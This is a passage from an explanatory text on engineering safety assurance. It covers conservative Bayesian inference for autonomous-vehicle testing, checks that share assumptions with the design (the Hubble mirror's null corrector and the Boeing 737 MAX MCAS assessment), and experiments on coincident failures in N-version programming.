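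Engineers seldom have a complete prior. They may only be able to say that they are 80% confident the rate is below some figure, and infinitely many priors fit that statement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes *conservative Bayesian inference*, which uses whichever of these priors gives the most pessimistic answer.

Suppose engineers are 80% confident, before any driving, that their car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The most pessimistic prior puts that 80% at exactly a tenth of the human rate. It puts the other 20% just above the human rate, where a car that is too dangerous has the best chance of passing. Now let the fleet drive 159 million miles without a death. The safer kind of car had an 84% chance of doing this, and the more dangerous kind an 18% chance. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the car is the safer kind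 is

(0.8 × 0.84) / (0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.18) ≈ 0.95

So 159 million miles are enough for a probability of 95%. If the engineers had started with 90% confidence, they would have needed only 76 million miles. With 50%, they would have needed 300 million, more than the classical formula requires.

The gain depends on believing the car is probably *much* safer than required. If the engineers were 80% confident only that it was at least as safe as a human driver, the most pessimistic prior would put that 80% exactly at the human rate and the rest just above it. Safe and unsafe cars would then be practically indistinguishable, and the probability that the car was safe enough would stay at 80% however far the fleet drove.

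*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible amount. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 example is a warning against relying on this too much. If testers have only 1,000 hours and want to show that a system is as likely as not to run for a million hours without failing, they essentially have to believe it before they start. That belief has to come from sources such as proofs, reviews or earlier projects. If none of these covered the residents' habits, the prior will be too optimistic.

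Researchers have since extended the method to systems that change. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), engineers can carry over evidence from before a software update if they can assume that the update improved the system. This partly answers Koopman's objection, but the assumption needs its own evidence, since updates sometimes make a system worse.

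### Enough evidence to decide

Evidence that a system serves its purpose can never be complete, but it can be sufficient for a decision. An office manager choosing a door lock might reasonably decide after watching the entrance for a week, because more observation would probably not change the choice and a mistake would cost little to fix. That much evidence would be far too little for an aircraft's flight controls.

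Waiting for more evidence also has drawbacks. Kalra and Paddock note that about 32,000 people a year were dying on American roads, and that wrongly failing a car that was safer than human drivers would prolong the danger from those drivers. Easterbrook similarly argues that analysts can never reduce the risk of a missed requirement to zero, and that for many ordinary systems perfecting the specification would cost more than it was worth.

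For some claims, though, the evidence is insufficient. The aviation standard that Littlewood and Strigini criticised in 1993 set no numerical limits for software errors, because the available methods of estimating them were not trustworthy enough. It relied on good engineering practice instead. They objected that a very low failure rate was still necessary, and that regulators were accepting a method that could not show the software had achieved it. In 2011 they acknowledged that some people called this description a caricature, while others used their arguments to defend the standard, reasoning that it makes no sense to demand proof of a 10⁻⁹ failure rate if nobody can provide it.

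Littlewood and Strigini replied that the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone quantifies it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, takes the middle position that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in all, so standards are unlikely to require it. Engineers who merely follow a standard may therefore miss opportunities to reduce risk.

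If the evidence falls short, Littlewood and Strigini see three honest options. People can choose not to use the system, use it knowing that confidence in its safety is limited, or lower the requirement, at least at first. They regard lowering it as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which technical evidence cannot settle. For this to be a real choice, the people who bear the risk need to know what the engineers have shown, for which version of the system and under which conditions.

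Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and regulations that authorities can revise as they learn more. The 2026 paper on operational data describes a mathematical version of this idea, called "confidence bootstrapping". A company releases its cars in stages and uses their record of safe driving so far to judge how confident it can be in their safety for a limited period ahead. The early stages keep the total risk small while there is still little evidence.

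## Checks that share the assumptions they are meant to test

Engineers do most of their checking on test benches and in simulators, before a company releases its cars in stages and learns from how they perform on real roads. They build these benches and simulators from what they believe about the world. If one of those beliefs is false and the specification also depends on it, a system can pass every check and still fail in use.

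### What a pass is worth

A review, a simulation or a trial with users can test the hypothesis that a specification captures the system's purpose. How much a pass should raise our confidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a pass if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of a pass if it is false. If the ratio is 20, a pass is strong evidence that the specification is sound, but if it is 1, a pass is no evidence because a wrong specification is just as likely to pass as a sound one.

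Suppose the supplier of the care-home lock tests it with volunteers, who each get a password and promise to keep it private. Some strangers then try to get in, and all of them fail. The result would be the same whether or not the home's residents share passwords, because the volunteers don't share theirs. The belief that people keep their passwords private is a *shared assumption*, meaning one used both in writing the specification and in designing the check on it.

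The trial can still reveal some mistakes in the specification, though not the one about residents. If the specification had required the door to stay unlocked for a minute after each entry, a stranger would probably have walked in behind a volunteer.

### A worked example

Suppose 10% of specifications of some kind are wrong, and that 60% of the wrong ones are wrong because of an assumption shared with the check. The check never flags a sound specification. It catches 95% of the other errors and none of the shared ones. For 1,000 specifications, the average results are:

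| | Before any check | Pass one such check | Pass two such checks | Pass one check that catches 95% of *all* errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| **Wrong because of the shared assumption** | 60 | 60 | 60 | 3 |
| **Wrong for another reason** | 40 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| **Proportion wrong** | 10% | 6.4% | 6.26% | 0.55% |

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 specifications are wrong, 60 of them because of an assumption that the check shares and so cannot detect. If the check catches 95% of the other 40 and passes every correct specification, the chance that a specification is wrong falls from 10% to 6.4% once it passes. Passing a second check with the same assumption makes almost no difference, even if we generously assume that this check catches 95% of the other errors the first one missed. However many such checks are added, the 60 shared errors remain among at least 960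 specifications that pass, so the chance of error never falls below 6.25%. A single check that caught 95% of all errors would reduce it to 0.55%.

The difference comes from the likelihood ratios. A sound specification always passes the first kind of check and a wrong one passes 62% of the time, so the ratio is 1/0.62, or about 1.6. For the check that catches 95% of all errors, the ratio is 1/0.05, or 20. Multiplying the odds before a check by its ratio gives the odds afterwards. The odds that the specification is sound start at 9 to 1 and rise to about 14.5 to 1 after the first kind of check, or 180 to 1 after the second.

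A rough check that avoids the shared assumption can be more useful than another precise check that relies on it. Suppose specifications that pass the first check then go through a second, which catches only half of the shared errors and nothing else. Of the 932 specifications that pass both, 32 (3.4%) are wrong. The second check would be a poor choice on its own, because 7.2% of the specifications it passed would be wrong.

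*The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) examines the idea that two separate arguments for a system's safety should give more confidence than either alone. The informal reason is similar to the case for building two different versions of a system. In the paper's example, how much confidence the second argument adds depends on whether it can expose errors that the first cannot.

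These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the proportion of shared errors. If it were 10% instead of 60%, repeated checks could reduce the chance of a wrong specification to about 1.1%. Engineers seldom know this proportion or the starting chance of a wrong specification, assumed here to be 10%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat such starting confidence as a subjective probability in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. An engineer who forgets about the shared assumption will be too confident before and after the check.

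### When a check fails

The example assumes that a check never flags a sound specification. Real checks sometimes do, and then people have to decide what to blame.

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that scientists can never test a hypothesis entirely on its own, because they need other assumptions to predict what they will observe. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point well beyond physics, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis. If H is the hypothesis, A the background assumptions and O the predicted observation, then:

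*H*, *A* ⊢ *O*

If a trial does not produce the predicted result, the specification or at least one of the trial's assumptions must be wrong, but logic alone does not show which. If a stranger gets through the door during the trial, the specification may be wrong. But a volunteer may not have acted as promised, or the observer may have mistaken a new nurse for a stranger, so the supplier can always defend the specification by blaming the trial.

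Sometimes the supplier would be right to do so, and further evidence can help decide. Somebody could ask the volunteers whether they gave a password away, or look up the new nurse. The danger is that people accept a convenient explanation without checking it, as happened during the making of the Hubble Space Telescope.

### How Hubble's mirror got the wrong shape

NASA launched Hubble on 24 April 1990 and discovered within two months that it could not focus properly. The telescope was supposed to concentrate 70% of a star's light within 0.1 arcseconds of the centre of the image, but the light spread to 0.7 arcseconds. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traced the problem to the 2.4-metre main mirror, which was too flat towards its edge. The error was ten times the tolerance.

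Opticians make a telescope mirror by repeatedly testing its shape and polishing away a little glass. Hubble's mirror was hard to test because its curve was not part of a sphere. For such mirrors, opticians use a *null corrector*, an optical device that makes a mirror of exactly the right shape look spherical. They polish the mirror until it looks spherical through the device.

Perkin-Elmer, which made the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror, designed a new null corrector with two small mirrors and a lens. Its designers could calculate the template from the sizes of the parts and the distances between them. Those distances had to be correct to within 10 micrometres, but the lens was out of place by 1.3 millimetres, 130 times that tolerance.

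The records that might explain this are missing, but the board reconstructed the likely sequence in a laboratory. Technicians set the distances by reflecting a beam of light off the ends of metal rods. A cap with a small hole kept the beam centred. Some of the cap's non-reflective coating had broken off beside the hole, and the operator apparently measured to the bare patch instead of to the rod. The lens then had to move further than its adjusting screws allowed, so somebody added spacers.

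Perkin-Elmer polished the mirror until it matched the template to within 0.014 of a wavelength of the test light, which was better than the contract required. But the template was wrong by about 0.4 of a wavelength, almost 30 times the mirror's deviation from the template.

The final test used the same null corrector. The opticians had polished the mirror until this instrument showed a good result, so the mirror would have passed whether or not the instrument's lens was in the right place. Passing therefore gave no evidence about whether the null corrector was wrong.

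The specified shape of Hubble's mirror was correct, but the mirror was made to the wrong shape because the reference used to measure it was faulty. Sound verification would have found this error, but not the problem with the care-home door, which met its specification. In both cases, though, people used the same false belief to design the thing and to check it.

### The decision not to test the mirror independently

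Perkin-Elmer planned from the start to rely on a single null corrector for both shaping and verifying Hubble's mirror, and NASA accepted the plan. The company had concluded that no other device could measure the mirror to 0.01 of a wavelength, so any second measurement would be less accurate than the first. A test of the assembled telescope at full accuracy might have needed two extra mirrors at least as large as Hubble's, and would have cost roughly as much as the telescope's whole optical assembly.

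These reasons justified not repeating the measurement at full accuracy, but they did not justify skipping independent tests altogether, because a much cruder test could have found an error this large. Late in the project, an advisory group warned of the risk of a gross error and suggested simple tests. Managers did not seriously consider the advice, mainly because they did not think such an error was reasonably possible, but also because the project was behind schedule and over budget.

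NASA's board describes two opportunities for comparison within the same programme. Perkin-Elmer verified the telescope's smaller secondary mirror with two independent tests, and its shape was correct. Eastman Kodak made a backup main mirror using two null correctors of different designs, and the board had every reason to believe that its shape was correct too. Engineers could have used Kodak's mirror or instruments to check Perkin-Elmer's work for a gross error, but nobody did.

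### The instruments that disagreed

Perkin-Elmer had two other instruments that revealed the problem, although it had not intended either as an independent check. One was an *inverse null corrector*, which imitated the light from a perfect mirror and helped technicians align the equipment. Whenever they used it, they saw a distortion they could not remove, which they attributed to badly spaced lenses in the instrument. The other was an older type of null corrector made only of lenses. When they used it to measure the curvature at the centre of the finished mirror, it showed the distortion too, but they dismissed the result because they thought the instrument was less precise.

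The engineers called the main null corrector "certified" and the other two "uncertified", but they never defined these words, and the board found no document certifying the main instrument. Nobody had checked its spacings since it was assembled. The designers had meant the spacings to be checkable at any time, but the longest measuring rod no longer fitted after assembly.

The engineers who blamed the other two instruments needed to ask how inaccurate those instruments would have to be to explain the results. A proper error analysis would probably have shown that they were far more accurate than that. The board found that the inverse null corrector did have a small design error, so there was some reason to suspect it, but it was still accurate to 0.14 of a wavelength, and the distortion it showed was about three times as large. The lens-only instrument was accurate to 0.02 of a wavelength.

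Two poor instruments can also be good evidence together. Suppose an engineer thought there was a 5% chance that the mirror was badly wrong. Suppose too that each of the cruder instruments would detect such an error 95% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm for 20% of good mirrors. One alarm would raise the engineer's probability of a bad mirror to 20%. If the instruments' false alarms were independent, two alarms would raise it to 54%:

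(0.05 × 0.95²) / (0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.54

These numbers are also invented, but they show why it is a mistake to dismiss the alarms one at a time. Each explanation may seem plausible on its own, but it is much less likely that both instruments happen to be wrong in the same way.

Rodney's *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned*, a report on quality assurance, summarises the findings of independent optical consultants. They thought the main null corrector was the logical choice if Perkin-Elmer was going to use only one, but concluded that comparing it with the lens-only instrument would have shown discrepancies "too large to ignore". Rodney notes that Perkin-Elmer's formal defect reports covered flaws in the mirror's glass and coating, but none covered the equipment that measured the mirror. The conflicting data deeply worried some of the company's technical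 staff, but there is no sign that they formally raised this outside their division.

The faulty null corrector later proved useful because it preserved a record of the mirror's actual shape. Perkin-Elmer had left it untouched, and the board took care not to disturb that record. In December 1993, according to NASA, astronauts installed optics that corrected the error.

### Pilots and the Boeing 737 MAX

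The checks on the Boeing 737 MAX shared an assumption about people. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. A false reading from one sensor was enough to activate it.

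MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looked at how Boeing had assessed this danger before the aircraft entered service. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determines how strict the safety requirements are for the design, procedures and training. Boeing based it partly on four assumptions:

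- Pilots can readily recognise an unwanted movement and counteract it by using the controls in the normal way.
- Counteracting it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots will act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls, for example by re-trimming, which means adjusting the stabiliser.
- Pilots will follow the emergency procedures that they have learned by heart.

Boeing's pilots also assessed the hazard in a simulator, where engineers made the stabiliser move as fast and for as long as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose going down, and feel the controls getting heavier.

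But the engineers did not simulate the false sensor reading that would make MCAS do this. On the real flights, the same reading also triggered alerts that the two pilots' displays disagreed on airspeed and altitude, and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Boeing told the NTSB that the evaluation focused on how pilots responded to MCAS, whatever had activated it.

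The rating therefore assumed that pilots would recognise the problem, and the simulator test left out much of what might stop them from doing so. Pilots were likely to do well in the test whether or not airline crews could cope with the full set of alarms, so the likelihood ratio of a pass was probably a little above 1. The test could still have given a warning if pilots had struggled even under its simplified conditions.

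In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS to improve how the aircraft handled near a stall at low speed. Pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator, and the rating stayed the same. If this evaluation also left out the other alarms, it could add little to the first one, like the second check in the worked example.

### The same assumption in other parts of the analysis

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review how it had certified the Boeing 737 MAX. The resulting Joint Authorities Technical Review report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), identifies several other places where Boeing relied on pilots to act promptly.

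One of Boeing's checks on MCAS was a calculation based on a pilot response time of four seconds. FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before correcting a fault, often allowing one second to recognise it and three to react. Manufacturers seem to have treated these delays as a prediction of how quickly airline pilots will respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, or a little over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing assumed a pilot could easily overcome. The first MCAS movement on the Lion Air flight lasted 10 seconds.

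The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the four-second response time. In a NASA study it cites, airline pilots took substantially longer to respond to abnormal events, even when they expected them.

Boeing also concluded that repeated MCAS activations were no worse than a single one, because the crew would re-trim the aircraft after each. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The pilots counteracted most of these movements, but not all of the last few.

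The review team found that Boeing had reused assumptions from earlier aircraft about how crews respond to a false sensor reading without formally validating them, although MCAS had changed the consequences of such a reading. Boeing had used the same assumptions to assess flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with the FAA's regulations and guidance. Checking Boeing's work against that guidance would not have exposed the assumptions, because the guidance contained them too.

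On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, different pilots faced the same fault. After several unwanted movements, they cut off power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. But even they did not respond as Boeing's safety assessment had assumed. The assessment needed an estimate of how many ordinary crews would respond in time, and the simulator tests could not provide one.

Adding the missing alarms might not have been enough either. The review team points out that test pilots know which fault is coming and what to do about it, unlike airline pilots on a routine flight. A simulation with every alarm could still have given a misleading pass if the pilots were expecting the fault. The NTSB was also relying on preliminary accident reports. The crews' training and the design of MCAS contributed to the danger too. For instance, the description of MCAS was removed from the draft crew manual,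 which probably made it harder for crews to recognise.

Bringing in new people can help. After the accidents, the FAA appointed independent experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing to evaluate the redesigned MCAS, according to its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). But new people are not enough if they work from the same guidance, and experiments on independently written programs show that people working separately can still make the same mistakes.

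### Simulators built from the design model

A simulator needs a model of the world, and its builders often take this model from the designers' own environment assumptions (E). Suppose engineers test the controller for the level crossing, whose design depends on trains travelling at less than 20 metres per second. They simulate a million trains at various speeds below this limit, and the gate is always down in time.

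If real trains resemble the simulated ones, the formula in the previous section gives the engineers 95% confidence that the gate fails for fewer than about three trains in a million. But if one real train in 1,000 travels at 30 metres per second, too fast for the gate to close in time, the true failure rate is at least 1,000 in a million, more than 300 times the calculated limit. Running the simulation for longer would increase the engineers' confidence in their estimate without correcting it.

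For the same reason, a simulator for the early-warning station at Thule would probably have had no moon in its sky.

A simulator can also omit something without anyone deciding that it is unimportant. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noticed that the hand-operated trim wheel in Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the real forces. In the aircraft, a crew that has cut off the electric motor has to use this wheel, which gets harder to turn at higher speeds and when the stabiliser is further out of position. Tests in that simulator therefore could not show whether a pilot was strong enough to turn the wheel, although Boeing had assumed that dealing with the fault took no exceptional strength.

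Simulators are still valuable because they let engineers see what follows from their assumptions, including unexpected consequences, and practise situations that would be too dangerous in the air. Engineers can also break an assumption to see what happens. Members of the review team recommended tests in which pilots do not do what the designers expect, for example by failing to re-trim. Such a test shows whether the aircraft can survive if pilots fail to re-trim, but not how often real pilots will do so. Comparing the simulator with measurements from real use is a separate task.

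### Where the right answer comes from

A test oracle, which decides whether a result is correct, can share the designers' assumptions even when everything else in the test is real. Engineers testing the lift might use the design to calculate when the motor should switch off, and record a pass if it switches off then. The design assumes that the car then rises another 8 inches. If wear has increased this to 10 inches, the motor still switches off at the calculated moment and the lift passes, but a tester with a ruler would measure a 1.75-inch step between the car and the floor.

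A ruler is much simpler than the lift's sensors and software, but it is a better check here because it measures what the passenger cares about, the step between the car and the landing. It also does this without assuming how far the car coasts.

People sometimes judge a specification by whether it matches what the program does, as Misu and colleagues did in their study of Java specifications. If the program has a bug, a specification that accurately describes the buggy behavior will score well.

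The test procedures at Perkin-Elmer mostly did not specify what result to expect, so inexperienced staff could not tell when a pattern of light showed that something was wrong.

### Listing what a check shares with the design

Engineers can look for shared assumptions before running a check. They first list the beliefs behind the requirement (R), E and the specification (S). They can then note where each part of the check came from, including its inputs, any simulated surroundings, the people taking part, the instruments and the oracle. If a belief on the list also underlies part of the check, they should ask whether the check's result would change if that belief were false.

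For three of the cases in this section, the answers might look like this:

| Check | Shared assumption | Would the check reveal that it was false? | A check that relies on it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers try the door lock | People keep their passwords private | No | Watch who comes into the care home |
| Perkin-Elmer tests the mirror with the main null corrector | The corrector's lens is in the right place | No | Test the mirror with the lens-only instrument |
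| Boeing's pilots respond to a simulated stabiliser movement | Airline pilots will quickly recognise the fault | Probably not | Give unwarned airline pilots the false sensor reading and all the alarms it causes |

The checks in the last column do not have to be perfect. Watching the door will miss strangers who come at night, and airline pilots in a simulator know that something may go wrong. These checks are still useful because they could fail for a reason the original check could not detect.

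Such a list works only if people can find the assumptions and keep it up to date. Boeing recorded its assumptions on separate "coordination sheets", not in its requirements database. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this made it hard to see which assumptions a requirement depended on, and that there was no obvious process for making sure the assumptions stayed true as the design changed. Its members recommended reassessing assumptions throughout development. For the 737 MAX, this would have meant reassessing the assumptions about pilots when Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds.

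The list will also omit any belief so familiar that nobody thinks of it as an assumption. At Perkin-Elmer, "the certified instrument is right" was probably one of these. It therefore helps to have someone from outside the design team review the check, and to investigate any result that disagrees with the others before deciding which instrument is wrong.

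## How independent separately made checks are

Bringing in a second team, or repeating the work with a different tool, can expose a false assumption that the first team overlooked, but only if the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes. Researchers have studied shared mistakes most closely in computer programs, because they can run many programs on the same million inputs and count how often several fail on the same one.

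*N-version programming* prompted this research. Several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to one another, the programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority answer. Suppose each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures are statistically independent, meaning that one program's failure does not change the chance that another fails, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

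Even perfect independence would not help the care home, because three programs that each followed the password rule correctly would all unlock the door for a stranger who had a resident's password. N-version programming protects against mistakes in following a specification. But people also make mistakes when they write and review specifications, and the experiments show how much working separately makes those mistakes differ.

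### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of separately written programs to control the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals in Sweden. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The specification contained 15 conditions, such as whether a set of reflections fits inside a circle of a given radius, and each program had to produce 241 yes-or-no results.

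The students had instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

They ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th, the "gold" program, which came from an earlier experiment. Any difference in the 241 results counted as a failure. The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656, just under 1%. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together:

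| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Some coincidences would happen by chance. If the programs have failure probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₂₇ and fail independently, the probability that none fails on a given input is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

The probability that two or more versions fail on the same input is 1 minus *P*₀ minus the probability that exactly one fails. If failures were independent, the measured failure rates would give 127 such inputs in a million, according to Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The standard deviation is about 11, so the observed 1,255 was about 100 standard deviations too high. Knight and Leveson needed a difference of only 2.33 standard deviations to reject independence with 99% confidence.

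### The mistakes the programmers shared

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the cosine of a very small angle is almost exactly 1, so a computer with limited precision may treat two different small angles as equal.

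Other programmers had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, and did so by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and 0 degrees if it lies at one end. More than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. The mistake caused one program to fail on 231 inputs and another to fail on 37, all of them among the 231.

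Working at different universities or having more experience did little to keep programmers from making the same mistakes. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which the earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

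They acknowledged that they would have missed a fault common to all 27 programs and the gold program. They thought such a fault very unlikely, and its existence would only have strengthened their conclusion. The possibility matters more to anyone who treats agreement as evidence of correctness. Researchers in two earlier experiments had assumed that two programs were right whenever they agreed, so the researchers could not have noticed an error that both programs shared.

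Another earlier experiment, by John Kelly and Algirdas Avizienis, went further and used three specifications, each in its own language. But one person wrote all three, so Knight and Leveson called their independence "syntactic only". If the writer had misunderstood the problem, the same misunderstanding could have appeared in all three specifications.

### The critics and the reply

Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three former students objected that Knight and Leveson had measured a casual classroom process, with too little testing and a task too small to allow much diversity. In their own experiment, six teams had written flight-control programs under stricter rules. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, including only one identical pair. Later testing found five more faults, including another identical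 pair.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had published no statistical test of independence. Its specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led team that included Kelly, one of the critics, had since studied 20 programs developed by a similar method and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

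Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence, but the critics were right that care makes a difference. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a later experiment with stricter controls, in which 11 of 12 flight-control programs had no known faults remaining after two rounds of acceptance testing, which left fewer faults that the programs could share.

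Bishop also suspects that the missile problem is close to a worst case. A launch condition counts as met if *any* group of radar points satisfies it, so if a program misjudges one group, the mistake is hidden whenever another group satisfies the condition. Two programs with unrelated mistakes will therefore both look right on many of the same inputs and both give visibly wrong answers on the others. Bishop calculates that this effect could make joint failures ten or even 100 times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently. The effect cannot fully explain the joint failures, because several programmers made the same mistakes.

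In many of the other experiments Bishop reviews, the specification was the main source of common faults. In one, on a nuclear reactor's protection system, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, but so did 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. The testing had removed most of the coding mistakes but left most of the specification faults. Bishop warns that relying too heavily on multiple programs may produce "high conformity to the wrong specification".

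N-version programming can still be useful. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, single programs failed on an average of about 700 inputs in a million, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on an average of about 40. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. An engineer who has built one group cannot assume that it will match the average.

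### Why independent people fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that failures can coincide even if nothing connects the programmers. The students' failures could therefore have coincided even without a shared influence such as similar courses.

If a very large number of people write a program from the same specification, the proportion θ(*x*) of these programs that fail on input *x* measures how difficult that input is. Two programs picked at random fail independently on any given input, so the probability that both fail is θ(*x*)², but the difficulty varies from input to input.

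Eckhardt and Lee's own illustration uses coins, but it works equally well with two inputs that are equally likely to occur. Suppose 40% of programs fail on the first and 60% on the second. The average program then fails half the time. If failures were independent overall, two programs would fail together with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The true figure is

½ × 0.4² + ½ × 0.6² = 0.26

The reason is that seeing one program fail makes it more likely that the input was the difficult one, and so more likely that the other program failed too. In general, the probability that both fail is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty:

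E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance in difficulty across inputs is never negative, so two programs produced in the same way will, on average, fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

The difference is small in this example but can be very large when failures are rare. Suppose no program fails on 99% of inputs, and 10% of programs fail on each of the rest. The average program then fails on one input in 1,000, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher.

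A majority vote can fail more often than a single program. If 60% of programs fail on a certain input, a majority of three will fail on it about 65% of the time, and adding more programs raises that figure.

The same reasoning applies to reviewers of a specification, with mistakes in place of inputs. A shared assumption is the extreme case, a mistake so hard to notice that every reviewer misses it.

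### Using different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that people develop by different methods, such as different programming languages or kinds of testing. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty. Suppose method A gives the failure rates in the example above, and method B gives the reverse:

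| | First input | Second input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One program made with A fails** | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **One program made with B fails** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Two programs made with A both fail** | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| **One of each both fail** | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

One program of each kind does better than two of the same kind, and even better than the 0.25 that independence would give. The variance in the formula has become a covariance, which is negative if the inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be easy for the other:

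E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Bishop describes two reactor protection programs with faults in similar functions. One program's errors always produced a 1 and the other's always produced a 0, so the two could never be wrong at the same time.

Negative covariance is hard to arrange deliberately. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming it in a real project, and they point out that project managers seldom know which inputs each method handles badly. A second method may also be so much less reliable overall that using the better one twice would be safer. But if two methods are equally reliable on average and have different patterns of difficulty, using both should reduce joint failures even when the covariance is positive. This applies to a pair that fails only if both members do. With majority voting among three, three different methods can do worse than one.

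For someone checking a specification, this is another reason to follow a review with a different kind of check instead of a second review.

### Two arguments for the same claim

Engineers also combine different kinds of evidence to argue that a system is safe. A *multi-legged* argument supports one claim in two or more separate ways, for example by testing the system and proving that it satisfies its specification. The safety case for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor had two legs, one about the quality of the development process and the other about the finished product.

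Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, explain that if two independent arguments each justified 90% confidence, together they would justify 99%, because the remaining doubt would be 10% of 10%. They think such independence is unlikely in practice. They mention a study of physicists in many separate research groups, who were collectively overconfident about the values of physical constants for more than a century.

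They also show why a second leg of evidence is useful. Suppose a system handles 4,603 test demands without failing. If the tests represent real use, engineers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If they are only 99% sure that the tests represent real use, their doubt about that failure rate roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. More tests of the same kind can never reduce it below 1%, so engineers also need evidence that does not assume the tests represent real use.

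A proof may not provide evidence independent of testing, because the test oracle may share the mistakes of the specification that the proof relies on. Littlewood and Wright built a probability model that links doubts about the specification and the oracle. In an example they consider reasonably plausible, adding a successful proof to successful tests reduced the remaining doubt to a third of its previous level. That gain is worthwhile, but if the two arguments were independent and each gave 90% confidence, adding the second would reduce the doubt to a tenth.

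More surprisingly, Littlewood and Wright found that a second leg can lower confidence even when its result is entirely favourable. To illustrate one way this could happen with invented numbers, suppose that, after successful tests, engineers are 90% sure their specification is sound. If it is, they are 99% sure the system is safe enough. If it is too weak, the tests that relied on it provide little evidence of safety, and the engineers are only 50% sure. Their overall confidence that the system is safe enough is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 94%.

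They then prove that the program satisfies the specification. Weak specifications are easy to satisfy, so suppose the proof would succeed for 90% of weak specifications but only 50% of sound ones. Its success is therefore evidence that the specification is weak, and the probability of this rises from 10% to 17%:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17
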